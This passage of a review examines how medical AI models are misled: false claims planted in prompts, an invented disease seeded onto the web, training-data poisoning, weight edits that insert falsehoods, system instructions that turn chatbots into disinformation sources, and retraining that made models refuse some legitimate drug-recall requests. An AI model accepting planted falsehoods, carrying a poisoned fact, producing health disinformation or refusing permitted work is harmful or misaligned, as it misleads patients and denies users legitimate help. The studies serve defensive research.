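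Each model answered the question unaltered, then with one false sentence added, and then with the sentences for every answer option, including the true one. The main measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong once misleading text is added. The table gives the average rate for each kind of content.

| False content | Example | One false claim | Claims for every option |
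|---|---|---|---|
| Invented exception | A father says that the mother's recent vaccination exempts the family from preventive antibiotics | 64.1% | 23.8% |
| Altered threshold | A hospital protocol requires inhaled nitric oxide below a made-up oxygen level | 60.9% | 23.4% |
| Reversed relationship or order | A patient claims that larger samples make a significant result harder to reach | 53.4% | 17.1% |
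| Reinterpreted clue | A patient's daughter says that weakness and darkened skin indicate a vitamin deficiency | 50.4% | 18.5% |
| Irrelevant detail | A patient believes that a recent blister on the eyelid means a herpes infection of the eye | 20.9% | 8.4% |

Zhou and colleagues tested seven models, most of them released in early 2026. They ran four of these at two levels of reasoning effort, which makes 11 configurations. Average accuracy was 71.1% on the original questions and 38.0% with one false claim added, and the attack success rate was 51.5%. These figures fit together as follows. If models keep 48.5% of their correct answers, the share of all questions they still get right is

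$71.1\% \times (1-0.515) \approx 34.5\%$

The other 3.5 points or so of the final 38.0% must come from questions that the models first answered wrongly. This calculation is approximate because it multiplies two averages. Calculating each configuration separately and then averaging gives about 35.1 points kept and 3.0 gained. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the weaker models, gained about 11 points, which suggests that many of its answers change with almost any change to the question. Such instability also inflates the attack success rate, but not by much on average, since 45.4 of the 51.5 points came from switches to the option that the false sentence supported.

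When the models saw claims for every option, the attack success rate fell to 18.7% and accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as on the original questions. By the same calculation, the models lost about 12 points on questions they had originally answered correctly and gained about 11 on others, where the true claim presumably helped. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss both changes.

Attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time when the claim seemed to come from an authority, 65.2% when it had no source and 18.5% when it seemed to come from a patient. To check that the questions paired with each source didn't explain the difference, Zhou and colleagues reran three models on a sample of the questions with the sources rotated. Gemini 3.1 Pro then accepted 87.8% of the claims attributed to an authority and 15.7% of those attributed to a patient. This is better evidence than the Lancet comparison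 that framing itself matters, because the question, the wrong answer and the kind of falsehood all stayed the same.

However, models are only slightly more likely to accept a false claim when it is attributed to an official source than when it has no attribution. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at their higher reasoning settings, even resisted claims from authorities slightly better than unattributed ones. Presenting a claim as a patient's belief has a larger effect, making models less likely to accept it. That may not protect many patients, because people seldom label their beliefs as such when they type a claim like "Tylenol causes autism" into a chatbot.

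Even clearly labeled advertising can sway a model's answers. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases. A clearly labeled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. An advertisement need not contain anything false, so this result concerns the influence of surrounding text in general.

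Models that do well on the original questions are not necessarily harder to mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at high reasoning effort, had the best accuracy (83.5%) but an attack success rate of 65.0%. GPT-5.4 was almost as accurate (81.3%), but its attack success rate was 36.1%. More reasoning lowered the rate by about three percentage points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but raised it from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. MedGemma, which Google tuned for medicine, had one of the highest rates (65.1%).

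A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers also reviewed 89 responses. They judged that 34 (38.2%) were wrong, relied on the planted claim and could cause serious harm. The panel judged 75 of the 89 responses wrong, a far higher proportion than in the benchmark as a whole, so the sample consisted mostly of responses that relied on the planted claim, and the 38.2% does not apply to all answers. The figure also depends on a cautious rule for disagreements between reviewers, and it falls to 20.2% if both reviewers must independently give a response the worst rating.

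### Whether a model should follow its documents

Developers want some of this deference. A newer guideline should override what a model learned in training, and a hospital may have good local reasons for an unusual protocol. A model that rejected every surprising document would have rejected the 2015 trial on feeding peanuts to infants. For 14 of the 89 questions, the clinicians who reviewed MedMisBench were not satisfied that the original answer was still the best after the planted sentence was added. Some of the "successful attacks" may therefore have been reasonable changes of answer.

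Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested the limits of this defense. They took 203 questions that compare two treatments, and reports of the randomized trials that answer them. Throughout each pair, they replaced the name of one treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object, or a poison or illicit drug, changing nothing else. For example, a report on a blood pressure drug could become one describing the benefits of heroin. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 had to judge whether the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or answer that it was uncertain.

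The models answered "uncertain" about the substitutes more often without the trial reports than with them. With the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatment, whatever the substitute was. In up to 80% of responses about poisons, the model's written reasoning contained no sign that anything was wrong. One model, given a trial report that named a SIM card as the treatment, wrote in its reasoning that the term might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material.

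Following the supplied studies is the right behavior for the made-up words, because new drugs also have unfamiliar names and the trials may be the only evidence available. The questions also ask for a judgment "given these studies," so an answer that follows them is literally correct, even for heroin. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow the text they are given and do not claim to know where the boundary lies. These points justify reporting a document's contents accurately, but they do not excuse leaving out a warning when a claim is false. A pharmacist who read that mustard gas relieved asthma would report the finding and add that the paper could not be right. The models could have done the same in the version of the test that let them answer in their own words.

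The team also trained a simple classifier to distinguish treatments from everyday objects using the internal activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They applied it while the model processed trials in which "toaster" had replaced the treatment. The classifier labeled "toaster" an object at its first mention but a treatment after about six mentions. Inserting "toaster" into unrelated sentences from medical trials did not have this effect. The result covers only one word in one model, but it suggests that the model had the relevant knowledge and that the document overrode it.

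### Warnings, searches and retraining

The simplest remedy is to add a warning to the instructions. In the broadest test, brief reminders reduced potentially harmful choices in 19 of 20 models (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). That study used prepared clinical instructions rather than false claims. The rates below measure different failures, so they are comparable only within a row.

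| Remedy | Study | Model | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief safety reminder | Nordqvist | Average of 20 | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| One-line caution | Omar and colleagues | Average of six | 66% | 44% |
| Warning that added text may be false | Zhou and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3% | 48.3% |
| Warning that added text may be false | Zhou and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.0% | 28.5% |
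| Web search | Zhou and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 16.1% |
| Web search | Zhou and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.3% | 40.7% |
| Instruction to look for false assumptions | Sambara and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 55% |
| List of the false assumptions | Sambara and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 33% |
| Permission to refuse, and a reminder to recall the drug's names | Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100% | 6% at most |
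| Retraining on 300 examples | Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 0% |

Warnings reduced failures in every study, but most failures remained. Mo and colleagues had another model flag the implausible evidence before the tested model answered. The tested models' reasoning then showed more awareness of the problem, but their answers still tended to follow the evidence.

The large effect of web search was measured on very few questions. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave in on 22 of the 27 questions it had first answered correctly; with search, it gave in on 5 of 31. The questions came from a public collection, so the search may have turned up the answers. The open web also contains false medical information. In MedRedFlag, GPT-5 with retrieved passages accepted false assumptions in fewer responses (67 instead of 73) but also corrected them in fewer (75 instead of 88).

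Remedies that name the falsehood are hard to use in practice because someone must first identify it. Sambara and colleagues took their list of false assumptions from the clinicians' replies, and a patient who had such a list would not need the chatbot. Even when given the list, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted a third of the misconceptions. Chen and colleagues' reminder worked because they knew in advance which fact each request contradicted.

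Developers do not have to foresee every falsehood when they retrain a model. Chen and colleagues' 300 examples all concerned brand and generic drugs, but the retrained models also rejected similar requests about singers, writers and places. Because retraining can also make a model refuse legitimate requests, the team tested the models on 20 of them, half based on real drug recalls. GPT-4o-mini refused 5 and Llama3-8B refused 8. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance because the models explained their refusals, but a clinic that used either model to notify patients of recalls would have to write some of the notices itself.

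## How false sources reach models through training data and web search

In those experiments, researchers put the false claim in the prompt. A model can also pick up false claims from the web. Suppose a page recommends a made-up cure for shingles. If a developer trains a model on the page, the model may learn the claim and keep it until the developer changes the model, even if the author deletes the page the next day. If a chatbot instead finds the page by searching while it answers, the claim can disappear from its answers as soon as the page leaves the search index.

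False claims also reach models much faster through search than through training data. Developers stop collecting training text months before they release a model, but a search can return a page published that morning. If a new falsehood turns up in a chatbot's answers within days of first appearing, it almost certainly came from a search or from the user.

### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a disease that supposedly discolors the eyelids of people who look at screens too much. She wanted to show her students where models get their information. The team described the disease in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review (*Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Smithsonian magazine).

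The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on April 26. It reports that a program can recognize the disease with 92% accuracy, but also states that "this entire paper is made up." It thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise, and one of its references is labeled "Fictional Reference." The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on May 6. Its lead author is Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name that translates as "lying loser." It describes a trial on fifty "made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding.

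Other signs take some expertise to spot. Both papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, a range that runs from green to red, and the second uses skin types Q and Z, which don't exist on the I to VI scale. The jokes are obvious in the full text, but the first paper's abstract contains none, so a search system that fetched only the abstract would have found what looked like an ordinary study.

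Chatbots were soon describing the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition," Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discolored eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

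In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with periorbital melanosis, or dark circles around the eyes, at a hospital in India. The researchers diagnosed none of them with bixonimania, but in their discussion they call it "an emerging form" of the condition and give a reference.

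ChatGPT's answers about bixonimania were still inconsistent in March 2026. According to Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, one answer to the journal *Nature* described it as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label," and an answer a few days later described the disease as real. After *Nature* inquired, *Cureus* retracted the article over "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease." On April 10, 2026, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), for "fabricated and non-authentic content" after it had been online for 23 months. The server has also taken down the first.

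The experiment had no control. The team could have asked the same questions about a second invented disease that it had published nothing about. Without that comparison, Copilot's remark is weak evidence, because models often elaborate on an invented term that appears only in the question, as Omar and colleagues found. The conversation about symptoms is much better evidence, because a model is very unlikely to respond to a description of pink eyelids with the word "bixonimania" unless the word was in its training data or search results. The demonstration therefore shows that a handful of posts can put an invented disease into a chatbot's answers. It does not show how often this happens, since the team did not publish how many questions failed to bring up the disease. It also does not show that a patient with sore eyes would have seen the name, which came up only after the more likely diagnoses.

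The team did not separate training from search either. Osmanovic Thunström designed the posts with training data in mind, particularly Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that many developers use. But the April 2024 answers came too soon to reflect training, so they must have come from search. The first preprint had been online for less than a week by the end of that month, and the blog posts were only weeks older. The 2026 answers could have come from either training or search, and repeating the questions with web search switched off would have helped to tell which.

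Withdrawing the preprints mostly addresses the problem in web search, which now also returns articles about the hoax. It does less to keep them out of training data, because Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots. If a snapshot includes the preprints, a developer who trains on it could introduce bixonimania into a new model years after the server removed them.

### Clinics that sell stem cell treatments

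Bixonimania was entirely made up. Marketing is harder to deal with because the clinic and its treatment exist, and only the promises go beyond the evidence. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots, published in November 2026. Jeremy Snyder and his colleagues asked questions such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease or help with autism or cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries across five cities, and the chatbots supplied 5,025 links.

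Of those links, 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments, or about two per answer. Research institutions accounted for 49.1%, and government and other public institutions for only 3.7%. The commercial share differed enormously between chatbots:

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

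All six could draw on the same web, so most of the difference probably comes from how each company's system finds and selects its sources. This suggests that developers can exclude most of the clinics.

These percentages count links rather than false statements, so a chatbot that cites a clinic might still tell the parents of an autistic child that the treatment is unproven. But Snyder says that many of the stem cell businesses make unsupported claims about all three conditions, and parents who follow the link may read them. The clinic's page may also influence the chatbot's answer. In the test that Shryock reported, a clearly labeled drug advertisement shifted models' choice of treatment. The Simon Fraser team did not look for such an effect.

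About 17% of the commercial links, some 200 in all, went to clinics offering applied behavior analysis, a therapy for autistic people that does not involve stem cells and that the researchers had not asked about. They believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches. They inferred this motive, however, and a clinic could also have written such a page to warn parents against stem cells.

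Checking whether a source exists would have caught bixonimania's imaginary university, but it would not catch false marketing from a real clinic. Withdrawal does not help much with marketing either, because a business keeps its website up, whereas a server can remove a fake paper once somebody exposes it. For marketing, it is more useful to check who profits from the claim and whether independent trials support it.

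### Summaries above search results

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, also depend on retrieval, and people see them without choosing to consult a chatbot. In May 2024, soon after Google introduced them to all American users, one recommended eating a small rock every day. The advice came from an article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion* that a geological software company had reposted on its website. Google responded by limiting the use of satire in the summaries, and the use of users' posts in answers that could give misleading advice.

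In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that some of Google's AI summaries listed "normal" results for liver blood tests without accounting for the patient's age or sex. A person with liver disease could have wrongly concluded that they were healthy. Google stopped showing summaries for some of these queries, but slightly reworded queries still produced them when the newspaper checked. Blocking a summary this way corrects only one wording of one question. Excluding a type of source, as Google did with satire, protects many more answers but can also remove good information, since patients' posts are sometimes the best account of what a treatment is like.

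There is little evidence on how often the summaries are wrong. Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease*, an article on an entertainment site, cites a *New York Times* finding that about one in ten AI Overviews is inaccurate. That figure is for Google searches in general, so the rate for health questions could be higher or lower. It also does not distinguish summaries that repeat a false page from those that misstate a true one.

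### Poisoned training data

To find out what false text does in training, researchers need to train one model with it and a similar model without it. Alber, Yang and colleagues did this in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in early 2025. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of the study, they simulated an attack by adding false medical information to a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, the lead researchers' institution, instead reports that the false text went into GPT-4 and Llama 2. The agency's account must be the right one, because outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4 from scratch.

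Corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful medical output. For a model trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, like GLM-5, that share would be 285 million tokens, or about two thousand books. An attacker would need that much text only if the attack's success depends on the share of data corrupted. In October 2025, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that the success of a different attack, which made models write gibberish after a trigger phrase, depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. If the same holds for medical claims, large models are easier to poison than the percentage suggests.

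The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. Benchmarks can miss poisoning because they cover only a small part of medicine, and most of their questions have nothing to do with the subject the attacker picked. Many are also multiple-choice, and a model may pick the right option yet write something false when it answers in its own words.

Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, points out that it used only one training dataset. Developers also filter their data and tune their models afterward, and a commercial developer's filters might remove some of the false text. But the web already contains plenty of medical falsehoods that no attacker planted, and according to *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs*, they persist in the datasets that developers collect from it.

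Because the benchmarks failed, Alber and colleagues built a filter that checks a model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph. The graph links medical concepts by established relationships, such as metformin being a treatment for type 2 diabetes. The filter breaks an answer into relationships of this kind and flags those that the graph does not support. It works whether the falsehood came from poisoned data, a bad web page or a hallucination.

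AMPLYFI's *Data poisoning* (2025), a software company's account of the study, reports that the filter caught over 90% of the misinformation, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall $R$, the share of false passages that the filter catches, with precision $P$, the share of its flags that are correct:

$F_1=\dfrac{2PR}{P+R}$

With $R$ just above 0.9, $P$ must be about 0.8, so around one flag in five was a false alarm. Precision would be lower where falsehoods are rarer. If half the passages in the test were false, the filter wrongly flagged about a fifth of the true ones. At that rate, in a clinic where one passage in a hundred is false, more than nine flags in ten would be false alarms, and staff would soon stop reading the flags.

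The filter will also flag a new treatment as an error if the graph does not yet include it, and it will pass text that omits a warning because there is no claim to check.

### Altered models

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, altered a finished model rather than its training text. They were concerned with hospitals, which may download a free model to keep patient data on their own computers. The download is often a version that another group has modified and uploaded again, and anyone who handles the model along the way could tamper with it.

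In one study, researchers inserted chosen falsehoods into language models by changing about 1.1% of a model's parameters, all in one layer. They tested 1,025 false biomedical statements. The altered models were much more likely to give the false statement and less likely to give the true one, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. The falsehood also spread to related text. After GPT-J, an early free model, was altered to say that nitroprusside, a drug for high blood pressure, treats high blood sugar, it also described the drug that way in answers to different questions. Changing the parameters directly worked better than further training on false text and affected unrelated answers less.

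Han and colleagues checked the models' general performance with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text:

$\text{perplexity}=e^{\,\text{average penalty per token}}$

Perplexity is calculated from the model's average penalty per token, the same penalty that developers use in training. Perplexity did not change because an altered fact that affects very few tokens barely affects the average. For example, if the altered fact affects one token in a million and raises the penalty there from 0.1 to 4.6, the average rises by 0.0000045, and perplexity by less than a thousandth of one percent.

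A test can detect the tampering if it includes a question about the altered fact. When the researchers inserted false statements tied to 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam, Llama-3 8B changed its answers to 36% of them. However, a hospital does not know which fact an attacker has altered. It can get the model from the original developer and check that the file exactly matches the published one, but this offers little protection if the hospital needs a version that someone else has modified.

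All the models in this study date from before 2025, and later ones may respond differently. The attack also requires access to the model, whereas anyone can publish a web page. False pages are therefore the more likely danger for a patient using a commercial chatbot, while a hospital that runs its own model has to worry about both.

### Whether models' errors return as sources

A common worry is that a model will invent something, a researcher will publish it, and the next model will pick up the error from the journal, either in training or through web search. Some of these steps have happened, but nobody has yet traced a medical error through all of them.

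The *Lancet* audit showed that fabricated references get into papers. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) points to fabricated citations and invented authors in conference submissions, which indicates that the problem extends beyond medicine. The claim that models wrote most of the fabricated references is still an inference.

Bixonimania comes closer than any other documented case to showing a model's error entering the literature, but Osmanovic Thunström's team made up the disease before it appeared in *Cureus*. Banchhor and colleagues may have got the reference from a chatbot, or they may have found the preprint through an ordinary search and not read past the abstract. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the rise in fake references suggests academics rely on AI without reading the sources. That is a reasonable suspicion about the field, but it isn't evidence that it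 happened with this article.

She also said that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made models treat the disease as more real, but nobody tested this. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were already describing bixonimania in April 2024, seven months before the citing article came out, so the citation cannot explain those answers. When ChatGPT called the disease real in March 2026, the article, the preprints and the blog posts were all available, and any of them could have been the source.

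Fabricated references in published papers could plausibly affect models trained on those papers, because models learn best what recurs in their training text. If several papers copy the same fabricated reference from one another, a model trained on them should learn it much as it would a real one. Researchers could test this with the references that the *Lancet* audit flagged. With web search switched off, they would ask models trained before and after the papers appeared for literature on the same subjects, and count how often the flagged references came up. They would also need a comparison set of equally plausible references that nobody had ever published, because two models can invent the same title independently.

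## Health disinformation made on purpose, and how far it spreads

In most of the cases so far, the person a model misled was the person using it. A seller of sham cures can instead use a model to mislead other people. How much harm this does depends on four things that are easy to confuse: whether models will write false health text (capacity), whether anyone publishes it (production), how many people see it (reach) and whether it changes what they believe or do (effect). A rough formula connects the last three:

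$\text{people misled} = \text{texts published} \times \text{readers per text} \times \text{share of readers persuaded}$

If a seller publishes a hundred times as many posts but the same readers divide their attention among them, each post gets on average a hundredth as many readers, and the total readership stays the same.

### What models will write

In an early comparison of a model with human writers, *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked 697 people to judge whether tweets were accurate. Twitter users had written some of the tweets and GPT-3, a model from 2020, had written the others. They covered 11 subjects, including vaccine safety, homeopathy for cancer and the flat Earth. Participants recognized 92% of the false tweets by people as false, and 89% of those by GPT-3. The gap was much wider for accurate tweets, where participants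 recognized 84% of GPT-3's as accurate and 72% of those by people. They could not tell which tweets the model had written.

The three-point difference is weak evidence that models write more convincing disinformation than people do. The experiment was also a quiz, which made participants wary, and people scrolling through a feed may believe more of what they read.

Later studies tested whether commercial products would refuse to write disinformation. *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024) describes a September 2023 test that sent each of five chatbots 40 requests for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. ChatGPT wrote all 40 posts, Google's Bard wrote 37 and Meta's Llama 2 wrote 36, for a total of 113 posts in 112 minutes. The posts included invented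 testimonials from patients and doctors, and some addressed particular readers, such as parents or people newly diagnosed with cancer. Claude 2 and Microsoft's Copilot refused every request.

Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on GPT-4, so the difference between them came from how each company had set up its product. When the team tried again 12 weeks later, Copilot's safeguards no longer worked. The team reported the problems to the developers, who did not respond.

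A person can also set up a chatbot to give false health information to everyone who uses it. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) gave five models from 2024 system instructions to answer health questions falsely in an authoritative, scientific tone. They asked each model ten questions twice. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave disinformation in all 20 answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8, for a total of 88 out of 100. The false answers included claims that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. This is more insidious than asking a model to write a false blog post, because the person asking the question wants the truth and cannot see the instructions.

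Several of the same researchers tested consumer chatbots again in November 2025. Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, sent each of six chatbots 90 requests covering six subjects. Thirty requests asked for false claims directly and 60 asked indirectly. Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

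| Chatbot | Model | Disinformation, direct requests | Disinformation, indirect requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0% | 97% |
| Grok | Grok 4 | 63% | 58% |
| Copilot | GPT-5 | 47% | 77% |
| Meta AI | Llama 4 | 47% | 87% |

Gemini would have scored the same as ChatGPT and Claude if the test had used only direct requests. A chatbot that refused all 90 requests might still comply with others. If it complied with a fraction $p$ of such requests, the chance of 90 refusals in a row would be $(1-p)^{90}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 3.3%. The results also do not show that OpenAI fixed the weakness found in the *Annals* study, because in that study GPT-4o was configured through OpenAI's developer interface, while the retest used a newer model in the ordinary ChatGPT product.

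When the strictest chatbots refuse to write disinformation, they protect their own users' conversations but do little to limit the supply, because anyone who wants it can use a more permissive system. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, published in November 2026, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly all the medical disinformation researchers requested. Both are free to download, so users can run them without a company monitoring what they do. Image and video generators also vary widely. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards* reports that Reve produced harmful health content for 98% of requests, while ChatGPT 4o produced none.

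All the text models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current products.

### Who publishes it

Ashley Hopkins, the senior researcher on the *Annals* study, argued that if a technology is open to misuse, "malicious actors will inevitably attempt to exploit it" (Cyprus Mail, *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information*, 2025). That prediction is reasonable, but confirming it requires finding the disinformation in circulation, which a laboratory test of safeguards cannot do.

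The same team also ran a small search of OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish customized versions of ChatGPT, for chatbots that seemed to give false health answers. According to *AI chatbot safeguards fail to stop health disinformation*, a trade report on the study, chatbots in the store gave disinformation 97% of the time. Because the team was looking for chatbots of this kind, the figure confirms that some exist but is not an error rate for the whole store.

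Journalists have documented far more production of health disinformation than researchers have, and sellers produced most of what they found. On December 1, 2026, seven newsrooms published an investigation of ads for diet apps, supplements and health devices on Facebook and Meta's other platforms. *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was* (Silverman, 2026) describes how they traced the ads to Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company, and to its subsidiaries, partners and the companies it had invested in. In one example, an ad headed "Cardiologist Warns" cited a gynecologist and led to an article in which an endocrinologist and a neurologist recommended a diet app, but none of these doctors existed.

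The newsrooms analyzed more than 30,000 ads and hundreds of articles, obtained company records and interviewed former employees. They counted more than 70 fake doctors and health experts. More than 3,000 of the ads quoted the same endocrinologist, "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman," who appeared in at least 40 different photographs, according to Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse*. Many of these were AI-generated, stock images or impossible to verify. Sellers hired actors to pose as doctors long before AI could generate images of them, and AI may have had no part in creating some of the 70.

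In November, after the newsrooms had sent questions, Kilo announced that it was suspending sales of five apps and would require proof of medical claims, genuine reviews and labels on synthetic content, according to Antipov's Russian-language summary, *У вашего доктора может не быть ни диплома, ни тела* (2026). Lithuania's consumer protection authority has since said it sees possible signs of fraud, according to 15min's *Vartotojų apsaugos tarnyba apie „Kilo“*.

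AI makes such a campaign cheaper. Antipov also describes an experiment by a journalist at *The Guardian* who had no special technical skills. In one working day, for less than £100, she created an online supplement store and 12 fictional characters to advertise it, though she never opened the store.

Other fake doctors attract followers with free advice and then sell to them. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es, identified 232 Facebook pages and profiles, in English and Spanish, that posted AI-generated health advice. About 84 of them (36.2%) published videos of AI-generated characters posing as doctors. One such character claimed that four fruits starve cancer cells and told viewers to comment "NATURAL" to receive an e-book. Of 29 Spanish-language accounts that presented themselves as doctors, all published misinformation about illnesses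 and 41% published misinformation about cancer. Maldita.es was looking for accounts of this type, so these percentages don't apply to health advice on Facebook in general.

Some sellers exploit real doctors' reputations. Silverman found that the companies in the Kilo network used physicians' names and likenesses without permission. Pelley (2026) reports in *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* that physicians in Canada have warned of AI-generated ads that use the faces of prominent doctors to cheat patients out of money, and that there is still no clear way to have the videos removed. Looking up a doctor's license or hospital may expose an invented doctor, but not the impersonation of a real one, whose credentials are genuine.

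### How many people see it

Meta showed the ads in the Kilo sample 443 million times in the European Union between June 2025 and June 2026, an average of about one showing per resident. The true total is higher, because the newsrooms analyzed fewer than a quarter of the 135,669 ads they found on just seven Facebook pages, and Meta does not publish comparable figures for the United States, which former employees described as Kilo's main market.

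Indicator estimates that the ads in the sample cost between $4.5 million and $7.5 million. If that covers the same 443 million showings, a thousand showings cost about $10 to $17. The £100 that paid for the *Guardian* journalist's store and cast would buy only about ten thousand showings at those prices. An AI-generated doctor costs almost nothing to make, but a seller who relies on advertising must still pay to reach an audience. A former marketing employee told Silverman that Facebook ads for some individual Kilo products cost between €1.5 million and €2.5 million a month.

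Accounts that build a following can reach people without paying each time a post is shown. The 232 Facebook accounts had a combined 81.5 million followers, about 350,000 each on average, although one person may follow several. Maldita.es also found 1,046 YouTube channels with AI-generated doctors, and the channels' videos had about 1.84 billion views, according to Antipov. These totals measure exposure very loosely, because a follower may never see a post and a view may last a few seconds.

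Most medical chatbots that people publish get little use. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) covers 6,233 medical chatbots in the GPT Store, using data collected in January 2026. About 86% of them had had fewer than 100 conversations, while 15 had had more than 100,000. One developer had published 690. Few of these chatbots were likely to be malicious, but one built to spread disinformation would compete for the same users. A regulator trying to reduce harm would do better to examine the 15 most popular chatbots than to sample from the other 6,218.

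### Does a larger supply matter?

Fears about AI and disinformation usually concern supply. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models make it cheaper to produce fluent falsehoods, translate them, and adapt them to a particular place or audience. A seller who once wrote a single ad for everyone with diabetes could now write one for a retired bus driver in Naples who is afraid of needles.

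In 2023, the misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier responded to this fear by arguing that false claims were already plentiful and that most people see few of them because they get their news from a handful of familiar sources. People who want to read that vaccines cause autism can already find more than they have time for. More text therefore adds little unless demand grows or someone distributes it to new readers. Otherwise, the number of texts in the formula rises, but the number of readers per text falls.

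Kilo's advertising budget and the empty chatbots in the GPT Store both support this reply. It also applies to tailoring. An advertiser who wants to reach the bus driver needs data about him and a way to show him the ad, and a language model supplies neither. Menz and colleagues obtained posts for four different audiences in 2023, but they did not test whether those posts were more persuasive than a general one.

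The reply is weaker for subjects that little has been written about. Two blog posts and two preprints were enough to get bixonimania, the invented eye disease, into chatbots' answers, because no other text on it existed. A false page about vaccines and autism would have to compete with thousands of accurate ones. Patients with rare diseases are therefore more vulnerable to a small increase in the supply of false text than parents asking about measles.

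Distribution is also easier on some platforms than the reply implies. If a platform recommends videos from unfamiliar accounts, a seller can post hundreds of cheap variants and wait for one to catch on. The YouTube channels may have grown this way, although view counts can't show whether they did. Even then, the videos would have reached viewers through the platform's recommendations, which the platform can change.

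### Whether it changes what people believe

Evidence on how disinformation affects readers is the scarcest. Readers of a misleading article may already agree with it, ignore it or forget it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a 2025 experiment, notes that few studies had examined how AI-generated misinformation affects people's thinking. In *Generative AI and health misinformation*, Nan (2026) had to use an example from outside medicine to show an effect on decisions. When ChatGPT gave people wrong information about travel destinations, they changed their plans to match. The same review reports that labeling content as AI-generated does not reliably make people believe or share it less.

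Kilo's revenue rose by more than 70% in 2025, to €404.3 million, but this covers all its products and includes sales to customers who never saw a fake doctor. Antipov notes that the total sales made through fake doctors, and the number of customers harmed, remain unknown. Buying a useless supplement is also much less harmful than giving up insulin for it, and customers who did both would not be identifiable from the company's accounts.

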